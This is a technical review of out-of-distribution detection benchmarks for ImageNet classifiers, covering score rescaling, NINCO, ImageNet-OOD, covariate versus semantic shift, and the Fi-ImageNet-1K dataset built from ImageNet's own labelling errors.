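| Average of all 44 | 58.9% | 53.8% | 42.9% |

Rescaling lowered the FPR for 41 of the 44 networks. The three exceptions are all vision transformers trained with augreg, a tuned combination of image alterations and measures against overfitting. The winning transformer of 2023 belongs to this family. Its feature lengths already varied little and its classes had similar spreads, so dividing by length removed useful information without correcting anything.

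The success of the 2023 winner depended on its final training as well as its pretraining data. The augreg2 transformer started from the same kind of ImageNet-21K checkpoint as the augreg one, and its final training used a different learning rate and different image alterations. It classified known images slightly better, but its FPR with Mahalanobis was 69.8%, compared with 31.3% for augreg.

The weak results of CLIP pretraining were also partly due to the score, since rescaling cut the FPR of the CLIP transformer in the table by 21 points. Its FPR was still above the 31.3% of the augreg transformer with plain Mahalanobis.

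Mahalanobis++ also fixes most of the unit-test failures. Plain Mahalanobis failed 5 of the 17 tests on a ConvNeXt V2, 10 on a Swin V2 and 14 on a CLIP transformer. With rescaling, the detector passed every test on all three networks.

### The best results from 2025 and 2026

In Müller and Hein's comparison, the large ConvNeXt V2 had the lowest FPR on NINCO, at 18.4%. The large EVA-02, a vision transformer, had an FPR of 18.6%. The difference is about a dozen photographs, which is too small to matter.

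Müller and Hein are two of NINCO's three authors, so a test by other researchers is stronger evidence. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran one in 2026 as part of a comparison of 15 test sets. Of the 21 scores they tried with a large EVA-02 network, Mahalanobis++ did best on NINCO, with an FPR of 16.9% and an AUROC of 96.7%.

Rozumnyi and colleagues left 1,635 unknown or unclear validation images out of the known set, which probably raised the threshold and so lowered the FPR. The drop from 18.6% to 16.9% therefore probably doesn't mean that detection improved between the two studies.

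Better networks account for much of the progress since 2023. EVA-02 has an FPR of 29.0% with plain MSP, close to the 27.5% that the 2023 winner reached only with Mahalanobis. The comparison is approximate because the 2023 figure is an average over classes. Using Mahalanobis++ instead of MSP lowers EVA-02's FPR by ten points. Several other scores do nearly as well on this network, including GEN, which uses only the class probabilities and has an FPR of 20.3%.

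A detector can have a low overall FPR and still fail completely on a difficult class. The 91 fur seal photographs make up 1.5% of NINCO, so a detector could accept all of them and still have an overall FPR of 16.9%. Only per-class results would show whether the newer detectors have got better at telling fur seals from sea lions.

Detectors built on vision-language models such as CLIP have also improved. *ClusterMine* (2025) presents a method that draws its concepts from a body of text instead of relying on the known class names. It reached an AUROC of 95.9% on a set labelled NINCOv2. Maximum Concept Matching, an older method that compares images only with the known class names, reached 92.5%, the lowest of the six methods tested, but it had the highest AUROC of the six on the contaminated Places images.

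## New objects versus new kinds of photograph

A detector that rejects a NINCO photograph of a fur seal may be responding to the seal or to how the photograph was taken or processed. ImageNet's pictures came from web searches, while more than half of NINCO's come from iNaturalist and others from Flickr or a dataset of objects in a nursing home. NINCO's pictures may therefore differ from ImageNet's in framing, lighting, camera or processing. If so, a detector could get a low FPR by responding to these differences alone.

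Some of these differences are invisible to people. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) notes that datasets can be told apart even when their makers had similar aims. It studies a largely imperceptible cue, the traces left by JPEG compression. Two websites that compress uploads differently could leave different traces in pictures of the same seal.

### Two kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues define the two kinds of change formally. Let x be an image and y its class, with P_tr the distribution in training and P_te the distribution in the test. Covariate shift means that the images change while the link between image and label stays the same:

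P_te(x) ≠ P_tr(x), but P_te(y | x) = P_tr(y | x)

Every image still shows a known class. A photograph of an ostrich and a pencil sketch of an ostrich are an example. Semantic shift means that the classes in the test, Y_te, have none in common with those in training, Y_tr:

Y_te ∩ Y_tr = ∅

A photograph of a sea lion and one of a fur seal, taken on the same beach with the same camera, differ in the animal shown but not in the kind of image. A pencil sketch of a fur seal would differ from the sea lion photograph in both.

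Near-OOD test sets should differ from ImageNet only in the kinds of object they show (semantic shift), but most of NINCO's photographs come from different sources than ImageNet's. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K, whose makers collected all its classes in the same way. They then used it to test whether detectors respond to new objects or to new kinds of photograph.

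### Renditions, an ostrich and untrained networks

Yang and colleagues first compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet-1K classes, including paintings, cartoons, origami and toys. They divided each dataset into 100 subsets, grouping images that were about equally far from their nearest ImageNet photograph. They measured these distances with a ResNet-50 trained without labels on a different dataset. They then computed OOD scores with a second ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet-1K, and calculated each subset's AUROC against ordinary ImageNet images.

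At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct flagged renditions of known objects more readily than photographs of new ones. Yang and colleagues fitted a line to each dataset to predict AUROC from distance. For energy, the 95% interval for the line's starting AUROC was 85.0% to 87.4% for renditions and 75.5% to 77.9% for new classes. The intervals for ViM and ReAct didn't overlap either, but those for MSP did.

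The accuracy of the matching depends on the network that measured the distances. If that network is fairly insensitive to style, a cartoon and a photograph at the same measured distance may not be equally unusual. Classifiers also mislabel many renditions, and a low score for an image the classifier gets wrong could be useful.

Yang and colleagues also counted only the images that the classifier got right, to deal with the mislabelled ones. They set each score's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD and measured how many correctly classified images it also rejected. The corrupted photographs come from ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with blur, noise and other damage added.

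| Score | Ordinary photographs rejected | Renditions rejected | Corrupted photographs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 41.9% | 53.6% |
| MaxLogit | 17.8% | 58.7% | 65.6% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 61.2% | 67.4% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 68.0% | 73.5% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 68.8% | 85.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 80.2% | 91.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.8% | 83.1% | 92.3% |

MSP and energy reject similar shares of ordinary photographs, but energy rejects many more of the renditions. Counting only correct answers favours MSP somewhat, because a high class probability tends to go with a correct answer. The 19-point gap is still large for anyone who needs a classifier to work on drawings.

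The second experiment used a single ImageNet photograph of an ostrich. A ResNet-50 classified it correctly with almost 100% confidence, and all four scores ranked it above about 99% of ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues then applied a simple zoom. The network still classified the picture as an ostrich, with 98% confidence, and MSP ranked it above 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. The figure fell to 83.7% with energy, 61.6% with ViM and 61.4% with ReAct.

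One picture can't show how often this happens. MSP ignores the overall level of the logits, which makes it stable but can also cause it to miss unknown objects.

In the third experiment, Yang and colleagues tested the detectors on five untrained ResNet-50 networks with random weights. Nothing is in- or out-of-distribution for an untrained network, so every detector should have an AUROC of about 50%. The detectors did on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged heavily blurred photographs as OOD and scored noisy ones as more in-distribution than ordinary photographs. The same problem appeared with two other convolutional designs, except with ViM on one of them.

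An untrained network still filters the image, so blur and noise change its outputs. The experiment therefore shows that image quality alone can change these scores, but not how much of a trained detector's performance comes from image quality. Untrained networks tended to score the renditions as in-distribution, whereas trained networks tended to flag them, so the bias in the first experiment must come largely from training.

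The result near 50% on ImageNet-OOD is good evidence that its pictures resemble ImageNet's in basic properties such as sharpness. Yang and colleagues didn't run this test on NINCO. Running it would take little effort and could reveal differences caused by NINCO's sources, though a network with random weights could miss subtle ones.

### Gains that disappear on ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues then compared nine scores on 13 convolutional networks, all trained only on ImageNet-1K. One of the scores, maximum cosine, compares the direction of an image's features with that of the final layer's weights for each class. Another, ASH-B, removes the smaller features, sets the rest to a single value and then computes energy. The table gives average AUROCs. In the last column, the known images are renditions from ImageNet-R instead of ordinary photographs.

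| Score | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | Renditions against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| MaxLogit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 36.3% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% |
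| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B does slightly worse than MSP, and no score beats MSP by a full point. Every figure in the last column is below 50%, so a randomly chosen rendition of a known object usually scores lower than a randomly chosen photograph of a new one.

Yang and colleagues attribute the lost gains to covariate shift. They looked at the pictures on which the newer scores disagreed most with MSP, and found that ViM tended to flag pictures that look like textures, while ASH-B tended to flag pictures that contain text. OpenImage-O seemed to have more of both. They looked at only a dozen extreme cases per dataset and did not count how many such pictures each dataset contains.

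MSP itself does about five points worse on ImageNet-OOD, so the set is harder, possibly for reasons unrelated to style. If its classes are closer in meaning to the known ones, that alone could explain why other scores lose their advantage over MSP. OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD differ in both their classes and their photographic style, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

One machine photographed all the items in *ICONIC-444* with the same camera, lighting and blue background, so its near-OOD classes, which are foods that the classifier didn't learn, have almost no covariate shift for a detector to exploit. On these classes, MSP had an average AUROC of 79.9%, nearest neighbours 84.3% and ViM 85.5%. GRAM, which uses correlations between features in the network's intermediate layers, reached 88.1%. MaxLogit and energy did slightly worse than MSP.

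Feature-based scores can therefore beat MSP at detecting new objects when the photography stays the same. It is less clear whether this carries over to ImageNet, because the study suggests that such uniform pictures give a network more orderly features, which suits these scores.

### New classes or wrong answers

So far, "in-distribution" has meant that an image shows a known class, whatever label the classifier gives it. Yang and colleagues call detection under this definition new-class detection. In failure detection, the detector should accept an image only if the classifier labels it correctly. If the classifier assigns a dog to the wrong breed, the detector should accept the image in new-class detection but reject it in failure detection.

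On ImageNet-OOD, MaxLogit is slightly better than MSP at new-class detection (80.5% to 79.8%) but worse at failure detection (84.1% to 86.9%). All the new-class images count as OOD in both tasks, so the reversal must come from the images from known classes. Yang and colleagues split these into images the classifier labelled correctly and images it mislabelled. The table shows how often the image named first in each pair scores higher.

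| Score | Correct known image above new class | Misclassified known image above new class | Correct known image above misclassified one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 54.7% | 86.4% |
| MaxLogit | 86.3% | 61.8% | 77.7% |
| Energy | 85.4% | 62.4% | 76.2% |

If a is the classifier's accuracy, the AUROC for new-class detection is a weighted average of the first two columns:

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) × AUROC(misclassified)

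The published figures imply that the classifier's accuracy is about 77%. MaxLogit loses 0.6 points on the correctly classified images, which lowers its overall result by about half a point. It gains 7.1 points on the misclassified ones, which adds about a point and a half. Its small lead therefore comes entirely from known images that the classifier got wrong.

In failure detection, those same images should be rejected, and they make up about a quarter of all the images that should be. MaxLogit does worse than MSP overall because it is almost nine points worse at ranking correct answers above them.

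The difference comes from images such as the dog that could be either of two breeds. This ambiguity lowers MSP but not MaxLogit. The low MSP is a useful warning that the predicted breed may be wrong, even though the dog belongs to a known class.

Yang and colleagues conclude that newer scores improve by ignoring the classifier's errors rather than by detecting new objects. This fairly describes MaxLogit's gain on this set, but the gain is still legitimate in new-class detection, where rejecting a misclassified dog is an error. MaxLogit would therefore suit someone collecting pictures of unfamiliar species. MSP would be better for a medical system that passes doubtful cases to a doctor, because a wrong diagnosis is dangerous whether or not the disease is a known class.

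### Why NINCO shows larger gains

On NINCO, the best scores beat MSP by wide margins, which seems to contradict the results on ImageNet-OOD, but most of the disagreement disappears when similar networks are compared. The table compares the average AUROCs from ImageNet-OOD with the AUROCs for two of the networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K and the vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

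| Score | ImageNet-OOD, 13 networks | NINCO, ResNet-50 | NINCO, pretrained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 81.5% | 87.2% |
| MaxLogit | 80.5% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 81.2% | 92.7% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 81.3% | 94.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 75.8% | 95.0% |

With the ResNet-50, none of the four alternatives to MSP helps on NINCO either. The large gains come with the pretrained transformer, a type of network that Yang and colleagues did not test.

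The effect of pretraining is clearer in the convolutional network BiT. On the same NINCO photographs, ViM did 2 points worse than MSP when BiT had no ImageNet-21K pretraining and 10 points better when it did. If ViM were only detecting iNaturalist's style of photography, it should have some advantage over MSP in both cases. But pretrained features might capture that style in more detail, so this result doesn't rule out covariate shift.

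ImageNet-OOD also differs from NINCO in that it leaves out animals. Some of the transformer's largest gains on NINCO were for animals such as the redbreast sunfish.

ImageNet-OOD is poorly suited to testing whether pretraining explains the gains, because a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K may have trained on the test images themselves. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, compared 54 networks and found that MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher for those with this pretraining, although they were hardly more accurate than the closest networks without it. This is less of a problem for NINCO, since nearly all its photographs come from outside ImageNet-21K. Bitterwolf and colleagues also checked whether pretraining helped more on NINCO classes that exist in ImageNet-21K, and found no substantial difference.

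Li and colleagues did find a gain over MSP on ImageNet-OOD with a different network. Switching from MSP to MaxLogit raised the FPR from 77.4% to 80.4% for a ResNet-50, but lowered it from 56.2% to 44.8% for the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from a huge image collection without labels. That collection includes ImageNet-21K, so prior exposure may have helped here as well. A large CLIP transformer gained almost nothing from MaxLogit, so extensive pretraining doesn't guarantee an improvement.

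Even with the ResNet-50, cosine similarity and relative Mahalanobis beat MSP by about 3.5 points on NINCO, while maximum cosine beat it by only 0.9 on ImageNet-OOD. The two cosine scores are not identical, and Yang and colleagues didn't test relative Mahalanobis. The gap is unexplained, but it could come from the formulas, the animals or the source of the photographs.

A small experiment could separate the effect of the object from that of the kind of photograph. ImageNet-21K has its own fur seal class, so a researcher could check those photographs by hand, then run a detector on them and on NINCO's fur seal photographs from iNaturalist, using a network trained only on ImageNet-1K. If the detector rejected the iNaturalist photographs much more often, the difference would come from the photographs, since the animal is nearly the same. The comparison would work better with several classes,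 because ImageNet's fur seals may include other species.

### Do detectors respond to novelty at all?

Li and colleagues object more broadly that a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its classes apart. A score based on it can therefore measure whether features are unusual or whether the label is uncertain, but neither is the same as the object being new.

They trained a small network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. This is an example of the dog-and-vehicle argument, with a cat as the known animal. A network trained on three classes is much more prone to such confusion than one trained on 1,000.

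Li and colleagues measured how much information larger networks' features contain for separating ImageNet images from ImageNet-OOD images. They trained a linear classifier on the features of examples from both sets, which a real detector wouldn't have. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one can't.

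Existing scores did considerably worse than this classifier, so they failed to use some of the information in the features. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unknown images, and the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The directions therefore can't be chosen in advance without knowing what kind of unknown images the detector will receive.

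Logit-based scores have trouble with ordinary images of known objects. If a photograph shows several known objects, the classifier is uncertain which one to name. When Li and colleagues compared only such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 60%. This is a real failure of the scores, because the photographs are clearly in-distribution.

They also report that logit scores perform at about chance on the "striped" pictures in Textures, and treat this as overconfidence about unknown images. This example is weaker because some of that confidence is justified. Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that these pictures often show zebras, a known class.

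By this argument, a classifier's scores aren't guaranteed to detect new objects. They can still be useful, since large pretrained networks now reject more than 80% of NINCO images. Li and colleagues themselves recommend that anyone using such scores pretrain on many classes.

They also found that training a small network to be uncertain about a set of extra images improved its detection of most new classes, but reduced its accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%.

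### Newer tests of both shifts

Recent benchmarks try to control image style in both the known and the new classes. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) divides ImageNet's own classes into known and new, so all the photographs come from the same collection process. A second version adds altered images, such as renditions, to both groups, so researchers can change the style without changing which classes are new. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a test that counts unusual images of 314 ImageNet classes as known and images of the other 686 classes as new.

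Other work tries to make the detectors less sensitive to appearance. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) examines medical and industrial images and identifies directions in feature space that vary strongly with colour. Removing these directions reduced a bias in several feature-based detectors. Nobody has shown that the same correction helps on NINCO.

Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, divide an image into parts, predict a known class for each, and check whether that combination of classes occurred in training. They tested this method on NINCO and four other sets, first counting only ordinary ImageNet images as known, then also counting renditions, corrupted photographs and newly collected photographs. With a vision transformer, their method beat another recent method by 2.1 points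 of AUROC in the first test and 3.5 in the second.

The method did particularly well on SSB-hard, but part of its advantage may come from wrongly rejecting images that contain known objects, which the 2023 audit found in 41.6% of that dataset. Its treatment of context also conflicts with NINCO's definition. Dai and colleagues give the example of an image of a dog and a shark in the sea, and consider the method successful because it lowers the network's confidence from 52.9% to 20.8%. The image is in-distribution under NINCO's definition because it contains a dog.

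Researchers still disagree about whether a detector should accept renditions. Dai and colleagues count ImageNet-R as known, so a detector should accept it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for new classes and altered images separately, but a detector is supposed to reject both, including the same renditions. A score that reacts strongly to cartoons would therefore do badly in the first study and well in the second, even if it detected a fur seal equally well in both.

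## Test images found among ImageNet's own labelling errors

A detector may reject a NINCO photograph partly because it came from a different website than ImageNet's pictures. Rozumnyi and colleagues introduced Fi-ImageNet-1K in September 2026, which avoids this problem. Its unknown images come from ImageNet's own validation set, where some images are labelled as a known class but show no known object. These images came from the same web searches as the correctly labelled ones and passed the same human check.

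Wrong labels could easily pass that check. Kisel and colleagues explain that crowd workers only had to confirm that the named object was in the picture, and were not offered alternatives. One validation image labelled "French horn" shows a concert tuba, and a worker who knew little about brass instruments could easily have accepted the label.

### The images ReImageNet left without a label

To find such images, Rozumnyi and colleagues started from ReImageNet, in which Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation images. The ReImageNet annotators marked 474 images "None of ImageNet classes" and, where they had any doubt, marked another 2,123 "Not sure". This left 2,597 images (5.2%) without a class.

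ReImageNet's class definitions affect which images are in this group. Before labelling a class, the annotators looked through its images and wrote a definition that fit them. If the class name was misleading, they preferred renaming the class to discarding its images. For example, Kisel and colleagues found that every validation image labelled "canoe" shows a kayak, so a definition based on those images would include kayaks. A mistake that affects most of a class can therefore be missing from the pool, so the 2,597 images are probably mostly isolated mistakes.

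### How an electric ray became a Denison barb

One of the validation images labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a small striped aquarium fish. ImageNet-1K has no class for it, but it does have other fish classes, so the annotators had to rule those out as well. For each image, Rozumnyi and colleagues gave them five kinds of evidence:

- **A description by GPT-5.4**, a model that handles both text and images. The prompt lists the 1,000 class names and asks for the one that fits the main subject. If none fits, the model gives the most specific name it can.
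- **A reverse image search**, which may find the page the photograph came from or similar pictures with a name attached.
- **The original label**, in this case "electric ray".
- **The closest known classes**, as ranked by a vision-language model, for visual comparison.
- **Commonly confused classes**, meaning those to which ReImageNet's annotators had often moved images with the same original label.

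The two lists of classes catch different mistakes, because the closest classes depend on what the picture looks like and the commonly confused ones on its old label. The annotators had to compare the Denison barb with the classes on both lists before calling it unknown.

Reverse image search can show whether a label is correct when the picture alone can't. Volkov and colleagues checked an image labelled as a Saharan horned viper, a snake that looks almost identical to the American sidewinder. They traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, which confirmed that it showed a sidewinder.

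Two annotators independently labelled every image as OOD, in-distribution or ambiguous. An OOD label required a specific name for the object and no known object anywhere in the picture. If the two agreed, their verdict was final. Otherwise, a third annotator joined them to review the image, which counted as ambiguous unless all three agreed.

For NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues started with photographs whose subjects were already named and checked them for known objects. For Fi-ImageNet-1K, the annotators had to name the subject themselves, so the dataset leaves out images that clearly show no known object but contain nothing they could identify.

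GPT-5.4's description covers only the main subject, so the annotators had to find known objects in the background themselves, perhaps using the list of closest classes as a reminder.

### What the review produced

The table shows how the annotators classified the 2,597 images.

| ReImageNet's earlier verdict | OOD | Known object | Ambiguous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the ImageNet classes | 205 | 197 | 72 | 474 |
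| Not sure | 450 | 765 | 908 | 2,123 |
| Total | 655 | 962 | 980 | 2,597 |

The 655 OOD images make up Fi-ImageNet-1K. They show 522 different things, most of which appear in only one image. NINCO can show that a detector accepts nearly every fur seal, but Fi-ImageNet-1K has too few images of any one thing to show such a pattern.

The annotators marked 358 of the images (55%) as close siblings of their original class, such as a black-footed cat labelled "lynx" or a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". The other 297 have a looser connection to their label, as with a cloudy sky labelled "wool" or a small waterfall labelled "valley".

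Some of these decisions are open to dispute. One image labelled "weasel" shows a tayra, a relative of the weasel from Central and South America. Kisel and colleagues point out that in American English "weasel" can mean any member of the weasel family, which includes the tayra. NINCO excludes anything that a class's keywords can mean, so the tayra would not qualify for it.

Another image shows a hexagonal pattern labelled "honeycomb". WordNet defines this class as a framework of hexagonal cells that resembles a bees' honeycomb, so some hexagonal structures belong to the class by definition. Whether the image is OOD depends on what the pattern is part of.

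Luccioni and Rolnick found roughly 1,650 mislabelled wild-animal images, and the review also helps to estimate how many of these show animals from outside all 1,000 classes. About 380 images in Fi-ImageNet-1K have an animal class as their original label, including domestic breeds. This suggests that most of the 1,650 show another ImageNet class or are too unclear to identify.

An ordinary OOD test counts all 655 images as known. The best detector for the large EVA-02, a strong network, rejects only about 230 of them. That is 9% of the 2,500 known images it is allowed to reject, so these errors barely change the threshold. The 980 ambiguous images could have a larger effect.

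### Harder than 14 other test sets

Rozumnyi and colleagues compared Fi-ImageNet-1K with 14 other sets, using the same EVA-02 network and 21 scores. The table gives the lowest FPR any score reached on each set. For the eleven older sets, the last column shows the lowest FPR on the sample from which Bitterwolf and colleagues removed known objects.

| Test set | Best FPR, full set | Best FPR, cleaned sample |
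|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| All eleven cleaned samples together | 12.2% | |
| COOD | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | |
| ImageNet-O | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | |
| Textures | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| Places | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| SSB-easy | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Species | 40.2% | 15.1% |
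| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1K | 65.0% | |

The best detector accepted about 426 of the 655 images. This is 17 points worse than on ImageNet-1K-OOD, the next hardest set, and 29 points worse than on the cleaned sample of that set. Much of the older sets' apparent difficulty comes from images that contain known objects. Places looks harder than NINCO before cleaning and easier afterwards, and SSB-easy turns out to be easy.

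All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best score for each set after seeing the results. Someone who has to choose a score in advance will usually do worse.

Fi-ImageNet-1K looks no harder than the full ImageNet-1K-OOD set by AUROC (84.2% against 83.3%). The two measures probably give different results because ImageNet-1K-OOD is contaminated with images of known objects, which can score as high as ordinary known images and so lower its AUROC. Most Fi-ImageNet-1K images pass the threshold but still score below most known images. A stricter threshold would reject more of them, but also more known images.

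Better networks help less on Fi-ImageNet-1K than on NINCO. Replacing a ResNet-50 with EVA-02 lowered the best FPR on NINCO from 59.4% to 16.9%, but on Fi-ImageNet-1K only from 80.2% to 65.0%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered the FPR on Fi-ImageNet-1K by an average of 4.7 points across seven pairs of networks with and without it. In the 2023 evaluation on NINCO, the reduction was between 9 and 30 points.

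Better scores help less too. With EVA-02, Mahalanobis++ accepted 65.0% of the images and MSP 70.5%.

The best of 30 supervised classifiers, DINOv3-7B, accepted 64.4% of the images when scored with the relative version of Mahalanobis++. DINOv3-7B is a very large network that learned from 1.7 billion images without labels, and Rozumnyi and colleagues trained only a final layer on ImageNet-1K. With the plain Mahalanobis score, it accepted 93.0% of the images, close to the 95% expected from random scores.

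### Giving the detector names for unknown objects

Vision-language models offer another approach, because they can compare a picture with any name. The model turns the image x and each name t into lists of numbers of length 1, written h(x) and t here. Their product is the cosine similarity, which is higher when the name fits the picture better. Rozumnyi and colleagues turn it into a positive number:

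a(x, t) = exp(h(x) · t / 0.01)

They then use a method called NegLabel, which adds a list of negative names, meaning names of things outside the known classes. If K(x) is the sum of a(x, t) over the 1,000 known names and N(x) is the sum over the negative names, the score is

s(x) = K(x) / (K(x) + N(x))

An image that fits a negative name much better than any known name gets a score near zero, and the detector rejects it.

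Dividing by 0.01 magnifies small differences in similarity, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the list of negative names has a suitable one. Suppose the picture of the Denison barb has a similarity of 0.27 with its closest known name and 0.31 with "Denison barb". Then a(x, t) is exp(4), or about 55, times as large for "Denison barb" as for the known name. If we ignore all other names, the score is 1/56, or about 2%. If "Denison barb" is missing from the list and the closest negative name has a similarity of only 0.24, the score is about 95%.

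Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several ways to make the list. The original method takes the WordNet names least like the known class names. For their own version, they asked GPT-5.4 for 20 lookalikes of each known class, such as "dutch shepherd" for German shepherd or "ticket kiosk" for cash machine. After they removed names of known classes, about 19,600 were left. An older method, EOE, prompts a language model for 500 unknown categories at once and uses a slightly different formula.

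The table shows FPRs averaged over eight vision-language models.

| Names used | Fi-ImageNet-1K | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known names only (Maximum Concept Matching) | 79.7% | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| EOE, 500 categories | 70.2% | 46.8% | 60.0% |
| WordNet names | 74.6% | 44.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 lookalikes | 58.6% | 50.4% | 55.5% |
| WordNet names and lookalikes | 58.8% | 40.7% | 53.6% |
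| True labels of the test images | 13.8% | 5.3% | 17.0% |

WordNet names work poorly on Fi-ImageNet-1K because the method selects names far from every known class, while over half of the images show close siblings of those classes. The lookalikes cover siblings much better. On NINCO, the WordNet names work better than the lookalikes, and combining the two lists works better than using either alone.

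Using more than 5,000 WordNet names made the results on Fi-ImageNet-1K worse for seven of the eight models, so the lookalikes don't give better results simply because there are more of them. Each extra name is another chance for a known image to match a negative name, which lowers that image's score and therefore the threshold.

Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the number of WordNet names and lookalikes partly based on results on Fi-ImageNet-1K itself, so 74.6% and 58.6% may be slightly better than a new user would get. With the best model, SigLIP 2, the lookalikes gave an FPR of 51.3%. Adding the WordNet names lowered it to 51.2%, the lowest in the study for any method that didn't use the true labels.

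### What the true-label result means

In the last row of the table, the negative names are the correct labels of the test images. For Fi-ImageNet-1K, there are 522 of these names, including "Denison barb" and "tayra". In practice, nobody knows beforehand exactly which unknown objects a detector will be shown. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) note in *COOkeD* that giving a model the names of all the OOD classes can be considered an unfair advantage. The list is also short and has no irrelevant names, so known images have fewer chances to match a negative name by accident.

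Rozumnyi and colleagues therefore treat 13.8% as a bound on what a better list of names could achieve. The bound is only an estimate, since a different score or network could do better. On SSB-easy, for example, the true labels gave an average FPR of 37.4%, while EVA-02 reached 30.0% without any negative names.

With the right names, five of the eight models had an FPR below 10%, and SigLIP 2's was 6.0%. These models' image representations must already contain most of the information needed to tell a Denison barb from the known classes. Without the true labels, the models accept many more images mainly because the list lacks the right name. The experiment didn't include supervised classifiers such as EVA-02, so it doesn't show whether they have the same information.

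The result is probably better than it would be for unknown objects in general, because the annotators kept only images whose objects they could name with the help of GPT-5.4 and an image search. Objects that models find hard to name were more likely to end up among the 980 ambiguous images, and a vision-language model might not recognise those objects even with the correct name on its list.

GPT-5.4 described the images for the annotators and later generated the lookalikes. If the annotators adopted its wording for some of the labels, its list could match the test images better than another model's would. Rozumnyi and colleagues didn't test this.

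### Why the images are so hard

ImageNet's crowd workers had mistaken every image in Fi-ImageNet-1K for a known class. An FPR of 65% on such images is therefore a poor guide to how often a detector would accept unknown objects in general, most of which nobody would confuse with a known class. For comparing detectors, though, selecting images by human mistakes is fairer than selecting them by one network's mistakes, the method Hendrycks and colleagues used for ImageNet-O.

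Some of these images may have been mislabelled because a worker clicked carelessly or did not know what the class name meant. For example, few people would probably mistake a cloudy sky for wool if they looked closely. The images' origin therefore does not guarantee that they are visually difficult to classify, although Rozumnyi and colleagues say it does.

The close siblings explain only part of the difficulty. Using only the known names, the vision-language models accepted 83.1% of the siblings and 75.6% of the other images. The rate for the other images is still well above the 60.9% on NINCO.

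### Similar mistakes in the training set

Another possible reason a network accepts tayras is that it trained on some labelled "weasel", as with the millipedes labelled "centipede". Kisel and colleagues looked at four classes from the weasel family and found many wrong labels in both the training and validation sets. Some of the images show tayras and voles, neither of which has an ImageNet class. They also found small South American wild cats among the training images for "tiger cat", which WordNet defines as a cat with a striped coat. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) argues that studying the validation images is enough to understand ImageNet's systematic problems, because the same procedure produced the training and validation sets.

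Fi-ImageNet-1K contains 1.3% of the validation images. If the same share of the training images show identifiable unknown objects, there are about 16,800 such training images, or 17 per class. This estimate is rough because the training and validation sets differ in places. For example, the training images for "canoe" include real canoes as well as kayaks.

A network may have trained on some of the test images. Kisel and colleagues found 797 validation images with exact copies in the training set, always under a different label. At that rate, about ten of the 655 images would have a copy. The real number could be higher, because an image with two different labels is more likely than most to have a wrong label. Rozumnyi and colleagues don't mention checking for copies.

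The effect of wrong training labels on detection is less clear. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 detectors on classifiers trained with correct and incorrect labels. Mislabelling 9% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 96.1% to 87.9%. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) traces this kind of problem mainly to known images that the classifier misclassifies with low confidence, because their scores overlap with those of unknown images.

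This evidence is indirect, because every wrong label in the 2024 experiments replaced one known class with another, such as a cat labelled "dog". A tayra labelled "weasel" is a different kind of error, because it trains the network to classify an unknown animal as a known one.

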